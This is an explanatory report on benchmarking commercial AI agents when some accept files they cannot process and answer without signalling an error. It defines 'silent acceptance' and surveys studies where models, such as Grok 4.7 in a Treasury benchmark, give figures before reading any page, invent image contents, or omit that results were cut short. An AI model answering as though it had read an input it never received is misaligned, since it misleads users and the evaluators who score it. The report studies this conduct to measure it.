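# Comparing commercial AI agents fairly when some accept files they cannot read and report no error

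## What happens to a file given to an AI agent, and how the result is scored

An AI agent is a product in which a language model (a program trained to generate text) uses tools such as file readers, code and web search to carry out a task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell agents, built on their ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models. People give them spreadsheets, contracts or scanned reports and ask for a figure, a summary or a finished document. Researchers compare agents by giving them all the same tasks, but a fair comparison is difficult when a product cannot process one of the files. Some products return an error. Others show silent acceptance, which means they accept the file, report no error and answer as though they had read it. Such answers can still earn points.

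An agent consists of a model and a program, called a scaffold or harness, that passes the model the task, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. In a commercial product, most of this usually runs on the vendor's computers, so an outside evaluator sees only the file that went in, the reply, any error message and sometimes a partial log of the steps between. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 agent attempts on nine benchmarks and found that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes an agent look worse than it is. They also found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged address without notice, so any statement about how a product handles files needs a date.

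### From upload to answer

An AI agent might receive an 8 MB Excel workbook with 5,000 rows of sales on one sheet and a chart on another, and have to find the northern region's total sales.

The product first has to accept the upload, and file size is the usual obstacle. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* set a limit of about 50 MB for spreadsheets in ChatGPT, and the web page displayed an error to anyone who had used up their storage. Programs use the same companies' models through an API (application programming interface), which returns a numbered error for a bad request. Anthropic's *Files API*, as of November 2026, accepted files of up to 500 MB and returned error 413 for anything larger. An upload that fails at this stage can therefore be detected both by a person using the web page and by a program using the API. The 8 MB workbook is small enough to be accepted everywhere.

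A successful upload means only that the bytes arrived. The service then checks the file's type, and one interface may accept a workbook that another rejects. Anthropic's API will store the workbook, but the "document block", the part of a request that gives the model a document, accepts only PDFs and plain text. Putting any other file type there returns error 400. The developer has to convert the workbook to text or send it to a tool in which the model can open it by running code. On Claude's web page, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* (as of May 2026), the workbook is accepted only if the user has switched on code execution and file creation. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* (as of November 2026), the Responses API accepted spreadsheets, but the Chat Completions API accepted only PDFs.

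A type check can also be wrong. In *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a February 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that PDF links that had worked on 23 February returned a 400 error from the 24th. The error message said the file type was not supported, although PDFs were supported. Even so, the developer knew at once that the file had not gone through and could act on it.

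Then software extracts the content, and from here on failure often looks like success. As of November 2026 the Responses API parsed only the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, added a summary written by a model, and left out charts in any file that was not a PDF. For the sales workbook that means 4,000 rows and the chart are gone, and the request succeeds. OpenAI does document this, and points developers to a different tool for sums over large sheets. Google's *Document understanding*, as of October 2026, let developers pass files other than PDFs to Gemini, but as bare text, without charts or formatting. (The page of the same name for Google Cloud's *Document understanding* listed only PDF and plain text in July 2026.)

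The file reader could report a bad extraction, but whether it does can depend on the file. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on scanned US Treasury records in a replica of Dropbox. Dropbox's file tool refuses any file over 5 MB with an error that an agent can hardly miss. For a smaller scan, it returns empty text and no error. Even a program that checks for failure can miss it. In October 2026, one of Google's JavaScript samples waited for a file to finish processing and then checked for the status "FAILED", but it checked the status saved at upload instead of the fresh one. If a file failed during processing, the program would still send the question.

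Whatever the reader extracts must then fit into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's API returns an error when a file is too long for the window, while other systems cut the text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints the instructions for an agent whose file reader stops at 2,000 lines by default, so it would show the model less than half of the sales rows. The instructions state the limit and explain how to request the next lines, so the model can still get the rest. Without such a notice, the model has no sign that text is missing.

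Last, the model writes an answer. No other part of the chain can tell the user in plain words that the data never arrived, and the model can do so only if something in its context shows it. Often the context does show it, and the model gives a figure anyway. In Tambi and colleagues' runs of October 2026, Grok 4.7 gave a number before it had read any page in 36 of its 210 attempts, often right after an upload to the document reader had failed. Most of those numbers were far off. In other failed replies, Grok cited a file that does not exist and, once, answered 1234.56.

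### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The grader is whatever applies the rule. For questions with one right answer, the grader can be a short script. Tambi and colleagues' script takes the number on the last answer line of the reply and passes it if it lies within a narrow range, about a dollar either way for dollar amounts. A language model can also mark answers, but it is less strict. Given the same answer keys, a judging model passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by one digit.

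Longer work needs a different method. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared each agent's work with a human professional's without being told which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an expert and an automated grader agreed 66% of the time, so both kinds of grading are quite noisy.

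A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. Irger, Hugie and colleagues (2026), in *Raiven*, compared their own chart-drawing system with three general models and scored every requested chart on five yes-or-no criteria. Does the chart have a place on the page? Are the marks of the right type? Do they show the right variables? Is the data real and not invented? Do the charts respond to each other, where the task asked for that? With N charts requested,

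score = X × (criteria met) / 5N

where X is 1 if the page works at all and 0 if it does not. In one task Gemini 3.1 Pro produced two empty panels and scored 0.6. Both panels existed, neither showed invented data (they showed no data), and the task had not asked for links, which makes six criteria out of ten. Each of those marks follows from the rubric, and the person who asked for the charts would have had nothing to look at.

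After grading, an agent's score is the points it earned divided by the number of tasks that count. Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks, ten of the files produce an error, and it solves 60 of the other 90. Its score is 60% if those ten tasks count and 67% if they don't. There is no way to tell from the data which score is right, so someone has to decide whether to count them.

Evaluation software differs in how it counts crashed and unscored tasks by default. *Scoring Policy*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives an example with four tasks: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash and one task that the grader left unscored. The institute's Inspect software counts only the first two by default, so accuracy is 1/2. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalError* describes a benchmark runner that records an error as a failure worth zero. Under that rule,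 the crash would count and accuracy would be 1/3. If the unscored task also counted as a failure, accuracy would be 1/4. Inspect users can also choose an option, described in UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, that scores a crashed task on the work done before the crash.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several cognitive skills, treats failed requests as missing data. It scores models using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker got right and how hard each question was. *GIM* maintains that missing answers can be left out without biasing the estimate. This seems fine for a timeout on a busy server, but the same rule also covers prompts that were too long for the model, so the estimate leaves out failures caused by the model's own limits.

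Sometimes the grader, rather than the agent, cannot process a file. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks as ungradable by their automated grader, which had no internet access, could run only Python and handled sounds other than speech poorly. They left those tasks out when they measured how well the grader agreed with the experts.

All of these rules work only if the evaluator can see that there is a decision to make, because of an error, a crash or a missing number. An answer written without the file looks like any other answer, so the grader scores it and it counts in the denominator.

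### Unequal delivery

Test conditions also differ between products, because an evaluator can rarely give them all a file in the same way. This mattered a good deal in GDPval, where about two thirds of the tasks came with at least one reference file. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its user interface to include a new feature for creating and analysing files. They ran OpenAI's models with web search and a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs. They also installed extra software in that environment, including LibreOffice (an office suite) and libraries for Word documents, old Excel files and engineering drawings, and told the models it was there. The note describing these setups gives no settings for Gemini or Grok.

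Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human expert's or better. The researchers sorted the experts' reasons for their preferences and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had often ignored the reference data, or had promised a file and not delivered it. These 2025 findings cover models that their makers have since replaced. "Ignored" also describes only how the finished work looked to an expert, so the model may have had the data and not used it, or may never have received it.

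There is a decent case for testing products with their features switched on, as OpenAI did, because that is how customers use them. But a gap between two products' scores may then come from the model, the tools or the file handling, and the scores alone don't show which.

Irger and colleagues recorded what each system received in more detail than most researchers do. Their benchmark had 100 chart-drawing tasks, and the three general models received their files and limits as follows.

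| Model | How the file reached it | Limit on the length of its output |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 | File attachment through OpenAI's Responses API | None set, so the API's default applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain-text document inside the request | 32,768 tokens |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inside the request up to 20 MB, separate upload above that | 1,000,000 tokens |

Raiven itself worked from a local copy of the file, and the model inside it saw only metadata such as variable names and types.

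These differences could matter because, under the instructions in the paper's appendix, the three general models had to copy all tabular data into the web page they wrote, and one table had 13,760 rows. Claude's limit allows fewer than two and a half tokens per row, too few to write out a country, a year and a few figures, while Gemini's limit was more than enough. If OpenAI's 1,000-row rule already applied to attachments when the tests ran (it was in the forum thread in February 2026), ChatGPT would have received about 7% of that table.

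On the tasks built on tables, networks and maps, Claude averaged 0.88 and the other two 0.97. The output limit may be part of the reason, or Claude may just have drawn worse charts. ChatGPT's score shows no sign of missing rows, but a grader looking at a finished chart might not notice them. The paper doesn't support a firmer conclusion because its two descriptions of the set-up disagree. According to the main text, the researchers cut files of more than 100,000 tokens, sent only the headers of map files and let the finished page load its data from a link. According to the appendix, they sent tables and map files whole, and their instructions forbade the page to load tabular data from outside.

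The problem also affects video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), a test of visual reasoning, sends the whole video to models that accept video and sends the rest two still frames per second, up to a cap that varies by provider. Even among ChatGPT users, the file types available can vary by model, plan and workspace settings, as OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* noted in June 2026.

Tambi and colleagues took the opposite approach from GDPval and connected all ten agents to one outside document reader. This gave the agents the same way to read files, but they still used it differently. Calls to the shared reader returned errors 6.7% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 36.3% for GLM 5.3 Flash, partly because some agents uploaded a file once and reused it while others kept passing download links that expire within minutes.

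## What counts as silently accepting an unsupported input

An agent silently accepts an unsupported input when it cannot process the input as configured for the test, gives the user or the calling program no signal of this, and returns an answer that reads as if it came from the input. For example, suppose a tenant uploads a scanned lease to an agent that cannot read scans and asks for the monthly rent. If the agent replies "The monthly rent is $2,400" without any warning, it has silently accepted the lease, even if that figure is correct.

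"System" here means the whole product, including the scaffold and every tool the model can call, because a model that cannot read a scan itself may have a tool that can.

### Why it takes all three

The first condition excludes agents that could have read the file but didn't. For example, it excludes Grok 4.7's early guesses about the Treasury scans, because Grok had the same working document reader as the other nine agents. A model can also ignore an image in a format it supports. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test that replaced every chest X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. One model, LLaVA-Med-7B, kept all of its correct answers.

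These cases mislead users just as badly, but the difference matters for scoring. An evaluator could argue for leaving out a task if the product has no means of reading the file, but not if it had the means and didn't use them. A supported file that fails to upload once because a server was busy is a separate case, since the evaluator can rerun the task.

If a product warns the tenant that it could not read the lease but still replies with a rent, it fails only the second condition. The signal has to reach the user or the calling program, so an error returned only to the model is not enough. It also has to be about the specific file, so a line under every reply saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't count. Documentation doesn't count either. For example, OpenAI documents its 1,000-row limit, but the reply doesn't include a notice that the user's sheet exceeded it.

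The third condition excludes an empty reply, or a message that someone will look at the lease and get back to the tenant. Either reply is poor service and may come without a warning that the file was unreadable, but the agent has made no claim about the lease, so a grader has nothing to give points for.

None of the conditions requires intent, and often nobody decided that the agent should accept the file. It is enough for a converter to return empty text without an error and for the model to carry on. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that standard training data never include a question whose image is missing or wrong, so a model gets no practice in declining. A vendor could also suppress errors on purpose, because error messages put customers off. The score is the same either way, and an outside evaluator can rarely tell whether the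 behaviour was deliberate.

### What it is easily confused with

An honest error comes from the software, as a message or a status code. An abstention comes from the model, which writes that it cannot answer. Neither is silent acceptance, but evaluators need a rule for what counts as abstaining. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views of a scene. In its runs without images, a response counts as an abstention only if the model explicitly states that it cannot answer without the missing visual information. Three of the models never did so. Gemma-4-31B did on 293 of 300 spatial questions but on only 21 of 700 counting questions. Because the same model can abstain on one kind of question and answer another without the images, evaluators who report that a product silently accepts scans should also report what they asked about them.

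A safety refusal can look like an abstention. An agent may decline to diagnose a skin photograph because its maker forbids diagnoses, whether or not it could see the photograph. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from medical images that were never supplied, and grouped safety refusals, empty replies and acknowledgements of the missing image as "No diagnosis found". That works for counting false diagnoses, but a comparison of file handling has to separate the three, because only an acknowledgement tells the user that the input is missing.

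Asadi and colleagues also distinguish a mirage, their word for a description of an image that was never there, from a hallucination. If an agent reads the lease but invents a clause about pets, it has hallucinated a detail within a real document. In a mirage, the model makes up the document as well. Only a mirage can count as silent acceptance. The grader can mark the pet clause wrong as an ordinary mistake.

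An agent might read a sales workbook correctly, add a total, and save a copy without the chart but not tell the user it is missing. This unreported output error doesn't count as silently accepting an unsupported input, because the agent could read the workbook.

Partial reading is harder to separate from silent acceptance. The sales workbook, for example, would lose its chart and most of its rows in OpenAI's API. If the user asks for total sales, the answer will be wrong but based on a fifth of the relevant rows. If the user asks what the chart shows, the model will have received nothing relevant. It seems best to classify the failure by how much of the content needed to answer the question reaches the model. The failure is partial reading if some of that content arrives, and silent acceptance if none does and the agent answers without signaling a problem.

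All of these failures are kinds of silent failure, a general term for any step that fails while signalling success, including steps well below the level of the agent. *SilentProbe* (2026) looks for them in the web services that agents call, where a service may ignore part of a request, a "silent drop". *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) instead defines a silent failure by its result, as a run in which the agent misses the task goal but produces no error or crash. In its collection of runs, SILENT-Bench, agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. The paper divides silent failures into harmful actions, which put the goal out of reach, and omissions, where the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. Omissions were much more common. Of 596 failed runs by one model, only 66 contained a step that could be shown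 to have ruled out success.

Their definition is broader than silent acceptance in one respect. In one of their examples, an agent looks up a customer's details, then transfers the customer to a human without changing the reservation. They count this as a silent failure because the change was never made. But the customer knows that the agent hasn't finished the job, so this is closer to an abstention.

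In another respect their definition is narrower. An agent that guesses the right rent from a lease it can't read has met the goal, so for Naagarajan and Streif nothing has failed. That makes sense for catching runs that need fixing. For comparing scores, it would leave out the most important case, because unearned points come from correct answers about files the agent couldn't read.

### Would the answer change if the file did?

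An answer alone doesn't show whether the agent used the file. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point about images, and so compares a model's response when it is given the image to its response when it isn't. A more exact test keeps the file but changes its relevant content, then checks whether the answer changes to match.

Call the original lease f and its rent y. Make a copy, f′, that differs only in the rent, which is now y′. Give the agent each version several times and compute

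d = P(answer is y′, given f′) − P(answer is y′, given f)

Say the rent is $2,400 in the original and $2,650 in the copy. An agent that reads reliably will answer $2,650 for nearly every copy and for none of the originals, so d is close to 1. An agent that can't read the lease can't tell the two versions apart, so d is close to 0. The subtraction corrects for an agent that would have guessed $2,650 anyway. It also matters that the answer changes to the new rent specifically, because agents often answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

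Results also depend on how the evaluator changes the input. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. After being trained to decline when the image didn't fit, the models declined every blank image, and most of their remaining errors were on wrong images of the same kind. An evaluator who tries only a blank file could therefore pass a product that answers questions about one lease using a different lease. A wrong image may also still show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues audited 3,000 such training pairs and found two where this was plausible.

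Passing the test shows that the agent read the file, but not how candid it is. In the chest X-ray experiment, several models shown the cat photograph answered "No" whenever they answered a question about whether a medical finding was present. Their answers had changed and were in a sense correct, since the photograph shows no pneumonia, but a doctor couldn't tell from a "No" that the wrong picture had been uploaded. Gemma-4-26B did better on 1,562 occasions, when it responded, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

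The test can mislead when an agent answers from memory. If the file is a famous company's annual report and the question is last year's revenue, an agent that can't open the report may still give the right figure from its training data. This is silent acceptance, because all three conditions hold and none of them requires a wrong answer. There is good evidence that models can answer correctly without the input. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images, and it beat both the leading image-reading models and the radiologists on the held-out questions. They also found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised models' accuracy, which suggests that some of the test material was already in their training data.

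If we change the revenue in the report, an agent that can't open the file will still give the published figure, and d will be 0, as it should be. But an agent that read the altered report might also give the published figure because it took the new one for a misprint. Then d is also 0, and the test wrongly fails an agent that read the file.

Removing the file doesn't help. Asadi and colleagues write that if a system's outputs don't meaningfully change when the image is removed, the system is by definition not basing its reasoning on the image.

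That claim is too strong for the annual report. If the file matches what the model already remembers, the answer will be the same with or without the file, even if the agent read every page. A changed answer is therefore strong evidence that the agent read the file, but an unchanged answer is little evidence either way when the model could already have known the answer. Practical tests of reading avoid this problem by using facts that nobody could know in advance.

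### Hard cases

Whether a scanned PDF is an unsupported input depends on the agent. Scanned PDFs often have an empty text layer, meaning that the file holds pictures of pages and no characters for software to extract. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that supports such files. It tries ordinary extraction first and, if it gets fewer than 50 characters per page, switches to optical character recognition (OCR), which recognises letters in an image. An agent with no OCR and no model that can process page images doesn't support the scan, so it silently accepts an unsupported input if it answers confidently anyway.

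A broken text layer is worse than an empty one because it has enough characters to pass a 50-character threshold. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) includes agent instructions that describe a faulty encoding as producing "well-formed rows full of wrong characters" and require the agent to check each file before choosing how to read it. Changing the rent in such a file would change the garbled text and perhaps the answer, but the answer still wouldn't be the new rent. If the system has no other way to read the page, this also counts as silent acceptance.

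An agent may write code to convert a file whose format the vendor lists as unsupported. If the conversion works, the input is supported in that configuration, because a comparison is about what the product did, not what the vendor promises. An agent may choose different tools each time, so one failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't process the format. If it succeeds in three attempts out of ten, it can process the format, and the other seven attempts are ordinary failures.

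An agent may also receive a document's text without its formatting. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tested this with 76 real policy documents in Word format, in which some requirements were marked in red or highlighted. The researchers asked models to list every requirement that the author had singled out, and a script checked the answers against the formatting codes in the file. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of marked requirements a model found with the share of its picks that were right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69 with the researchers' own parser, which passes colours on to the model. It scored 0.15 with Docling, a widely used converter, and 0.075 with plain text. No converter reported that anything was missing.

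Scores collapsed with plain text for all six answering models, five from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and none exceeded 0.075. Zhao and colleagues also stress a fourfold rise in false positives. With Docling, the model wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, against 1.1% with their parser. They take this to mean that a model guesses when the marks are missing. That may be so, but they didn't run Docling with all six models, and plain text, which also loses the colours, had a false-positive rate of only 0.5%. Two of the six models barely attempted the task. So losing the marks reliably ruins the answer, but it doesn't always lead to more false claims.

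Whether an agent has silently accepted an unsupported input depends on what the user asks about the file. If the user asks which requirements the author marked, and the agent cannot see the marks but returns a list as though it had, it has silently accepted an unsupported input. If the user asks for the deadline for expense claims, the same file is a supported input. If whole files were judged instead, nearly every product would count as silently accepting unsupported inputs. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten widely used programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and the output of every one differed from what a person sees on the screen. Of the 31 kinds of content that at least one program got wrong, 19 involved extracting something hidden from the reader and 12 involved dropping something visible.

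Li then built five kinds of misleading document and gave each kind to eight products ten times in October 2026. In one, a manual's footer held the maximum safe pressure of a pump. In another, a spreadsheet stored a total of 1,000,000 but displayed it as $1,000. In 64% of the 400 trials, the product adopted the misleading reading without noting any discrepancy.

| Product | Misled by the footer (of 10) | Misled by the stored total (of 10) | Misled across all five tests |
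|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Claude | 6 | 10 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 86% |
| Codex | 10 | 9 | 82% |
| Claude Code | 0 | 10 | 24% |
| Antigravity | 10 | 1 | 22% |

These files were designed to mislead, so 64% is not an everyday failure rate, but the features they use are ordinary. Li found footers in 56% of a sample of Word documents, and number formats that materially change the displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets. The footer results are weaker evidence about the four chat assistants at the top of the table, because Li only asked them to summarise the file, and a summary can leave out a footer that the system did read.

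Claude Code and Antigravity did best overall because they unpacked the files and inspected the parts, which is another reason not to rely on a vendor's list of formats. To check whether text extraction caused the errors, Li gave three models only the extracted text from four of the five documents. They answered wrongly every time, but correctly every time when given text from a clean version of the document. Asked for the maximum pressure, they replied that it was not stated, because the extracted text lacked the figure given in the manual.

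Under the rule for partial reading, the footer case is silent acceptance because the one line that decides the answer never reached the model. The spreadsheet case is partial reading because the stored number reached the model and a different number would have changed the answer, although the format that scales the number was lost.

The last hard case is a hedged answer, such as "The rent appears to be around $2,400, but please check the lease." This should count as silent acceptance, because people also hedge about documents they have read, and the tenant would take the answer to mean that the lease was unclear. Asadi and colleagues wouldn't call it a mirage, since their definition requires that the model express no uncertainty. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) separates hedging from reporting a missing input. It gave 28 models 1,116 science questions without the images and counted only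 explicit acknowledgements that a necessary image was missing, which appeared in 9.2% of the 31,248 answers.

"I can't see the lease, but rents in your area are around $2,400" is fine, because the agent discloses that it didn't read the file. "Rents in your area are around $2,400" is borderline. It doesn't disclose that the file was unread, but it also doesn't read as if it came from the lease, so it fails the third condition. Graders will disagree about some of these cases. Two people who checked a sample of responses for Ahmed and colleagues disagreed on 13 of the 140 with a blank image and 46 of the 140 with a wrong image of the right kind.

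## Why no error is raised, and whether agents notice

When a user asks an agent about a lease it can't read, several programs handle the request before the agent answers. Any of them could raise an error, but often none does. The service that finally receives the request may ignore whatever it doesn't recognise, and its limits may appear only in documentation that no program checks. A wrapper (code that translates between an agent and a service) may discard an error or part of a result. The model is then the last component that could detect that something is missing.

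### Services that ignore what they don't recognise

The most direct measurements come from *SilentProbe*, which tested live commercial web services with deliberately altered requests. The researchers asked one service, which searches a database of people, for people of a certain seniority at companies with 51 to 200 employees, and changed only how they wrote the two filters.

| Seniority filter | Company size filter | Results |
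|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

All four calls returned status 200, the HTTP code for success, and no response contained an error field. The service requires a comma between the two ends of a range, and its term for a vice president is "vp", so "vice_president" matched nothing. The zero result reads as though companies of that size have no vice presidents.

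Writing the range with a hyphen had the opposite effect. The service returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter, so it had dropped the filter. This silent drop is probably the worse of the two failures, because a zero looks odd to a careful reader but a list of 160,884 people looks fine, even though more than four fifths of them work at companies of the wrong size.

A silent drop can't be detected from one response, so the researchers compared three calls that differed in a single parameter (one field of the request, such as seniority). One call had a valid value, one had an altered value and one left the parameter out. To decide whether the parameter had been dropped, they compared only the number of results and the identity of the first five.

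| What the altered value produced | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A rejection | Honest error |
| The same response as the valid value | Normalised (the service interpreted it correctly) |
| No results, although the valid value gave some | Silent empty |
| The same response as leaving the parameter out | Silent drop |
| Anything else | Silent coercion (the service took it to mean something different) |

Live services made this harder. The researchers sent the call without the parameter twice, because databases change while people query them, and one count went from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between the two calls. One vendor used status 400, which normally means a bad request, to signal that it was overloaded, so the researchers repeated each call that returned this error before they counted the error as honest. Of 135 parameters, they left out 22 because the service rejected even the supposedly valid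 value, and another 42 because the valid value made no difference to the results. The services may always ignore some of those 42, in which case the study understates how often services fail silently.

That left 71 parameters from 27 vendors. For these, a program generated 219 altered values that a language model might write, such as a synonym, a different capitalisation, an extra space or a hyphen in place of an underscore.

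### Limits that no program can check

Whether an altered value led to an error depended on how the vendor had published the limit. If a schema (a machine-readable description of what a request may contain) lists the accepted values, a program can reject any request that uses another value. If the vendor states the limit only in prose, only the caller can apply it. Excluding values that services interpreted correctly, *SilentProbe* found that services reported an error in all 111 cases where the limit was machine-checkable. Where the limit was stated only in prose, 44 of 61 cases failed silently.

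This contrast is weaker evidence about vendors than it looks. The researchers reached all 27 vendors through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one account and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's check produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. As expected, the automated check enforced only machine-readable limits. The figure of 44 of 61 is more informative because it shows what vendors did with requests that passed the check.

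The study's authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors behind Monid and don't favour Monid. That is only partly right, since the findings are a good advertisement for the kind of check Monid runs. But the authors released an identifier for every call so that others can look up each result, and they also reported a weakness in Monid. When they used Monid to send five services a parameter that wasn't in the schema, one service rejected it and four ignored it.

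They also examined 2,501 public API descriptions from a directory unrelated to Monid. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable limit, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one limit in prose that the schema left out. Just 0.3% of parameters had a list of accepted values that appeared only in prose, compared with 2.4% among the services on Monid. They suspect that programs generate many public schemas from source code, which already contains the list, while people hand-write the descriptions meant for agents. If so, the problem may be worse in the interfaces that agents use most.

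To see whether agents run into these limits, the researchers gave ordinary tasks to twelve models from eight families. The people search has a department parameter that accepts eighteen terms, but its description gives only one example, "executive". The models chose a term the service didn't accept in all 88 attempts. They failed in only 9 of 178 attempts on two parameters whose descriptions listed the accepted values. When the researchers moved the list of departments into the schema, the same models had no failures in 89 attempts at the same tasks.

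An incomplete list causes a different problem. A car search described its condition filter as "used or new", though it also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned. Asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" on all 23 attempts and got back 21 plausible cars. *SilentProbe* calls this a semantic downgrade, meaning that the agent weakens the request to fit the documented terms. The three-call comparison can't detect it because the request is valid and the service answers it correctly, so an evaluator has to know what the user asked for. Putting the full list in the schema removed this failure as well.

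Undocumented limits don't always cause failures. One service didn't list the language codes it accepted and returned nothing for full language names, but every model wrote "en", "es" or "fr" because the codes are a public standard. Models also differ in how often they risk hitting such limits. When the people search offered all twenty of its parameters, two models on every call filled in a parameter whose value they couldn't have known, and five others never did. Two agents can therefore have different numbers of silent failures on the same service.

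*SilentProbe* tested request parameters, not files, so applying its findings to files is an inference. The inference fits what the vendors document. A program can check a file's type, and Anthropic's document block returns an error for the wrong one. OpenAI states its 1,000-row limit only in prose, and longer sheets go through without an error.

The remedy works less well for files. A schema can list file types and a maximum size, but it can't require a scan to be legible or a chart to survive conversion. A program has to open the file and inspect the output to check either.

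### Wrappers that lose things on the way

Even when a service or model reports a problem, the code around it can hide the report. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* documents a simple case. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. By default, it raises an error when the program sends a parameter that the chosen model doesn't support. A developer can change one setting so that LiteLLM removes the parameter and sends the rest of the request. If the missing parameter told the model to answer in a particular format, the answer may arrive in the wrong format, and an outside evaluator can't see why.

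Other services between agents and models handle requests similarly. OpenRouter, which routes requests to model providers, has an option called "require_parameters" that is off by default. Pydantic, whose software connects to OpenRouter, says the option restricts a request to providers that support everything in it. Bifrost removes three parameters from requests it passes to OpenRouter. Its documentation also says that a status of 200 doesn't show that the provider reused stored text, which saves money, and that developers should check a count in the response. These settings are for text generation rather than files, but they show that it is common for a request to arrive with less in it than the developer sent.

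A wrapper can also lose information when no error has occurred. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited part of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs with wrappers that let AI agents use them. For each of 15 biological tools, a language model read the documentation, release notes and bug reports and suggested where information might go missing. An agent then answered questions that depended on that information. Two of the authors checked the results by hand and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases, including 52 that arose in the tool's API and 25 in the wrapper.

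The website of AMPSphere, a database of peptides that may kill microbes, shows the predicted probability that each peptide works, but the AMPSphere API omits this figure. The API of ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but a wrapper drops the mark, so the agent can't tell those submissions from the rest. Both the AMPSphere API and the ClinVar wrapper returned valid responses with a field missing, and no program crashed or rejected anything.

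The agent itself was at fault much less often. In one such mistake, it took a number from ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on gene regulation, for a general confidence score, when the number was statistical significance on a logarithmic scale. Singh and colleagues also noticed that the agent usually told the user when a login was refused or a service was unavailable, but often didn't mention that a wrapper might have cut a result short.

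These numbers don't measure how common such failures are, because the audit targeted places where they were already suspected. The definition is also broad, covering any result that is incomplete for the task. A service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records counts if the agent then describes them as "the records". Under the definitions used for files, that would be partial reading, while a missing field would be closer to silent acceptance if the question was about that field. The finding about where the failures arose is more useful, because a better model can't restore a field that a wrapper has removed, although it might detect the gap and report it.

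### What agents do with a bad result

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately broke agents' tools and measured how often the agents noticed. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. In most runs, one tool call went wrong. Sometimes the agent got an explicit error because the call timed out, the tool had disappeared or a parameter had a new name. In other runs, the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60% off or a list with one item missing. Without knowing whether there had been a fault, a separate model then read what the agent said next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

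The agents treated 91.3% of explicit errors as problems, but only 58.8% of wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where nothing had gone wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be complaints they would have made anyway. Relative to that baseline, a wrong value raised the rate by 32 percentage points and an explicit error by about 64.

The type of explicit error made almost no difference. The rates for a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter were within a point of each other, though these errors call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the presence of an error message than to the content of a result. That would explain much about how agents handle unreadable files, since a converter that returns empty text sends no error message.

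Two obvious remedies, reasoning models and an instruction to check results, didn't help. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before they answer with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but were no more likely to recover. With one pair of models, Kraishan also added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

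These rates may not apply to current products. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. The judging model agreed with a human on 86% of a sample, which is decent but leaves room for error. A file that an agent can't read often produces nothing, which should be easier to notice than a number that is 30% too high.

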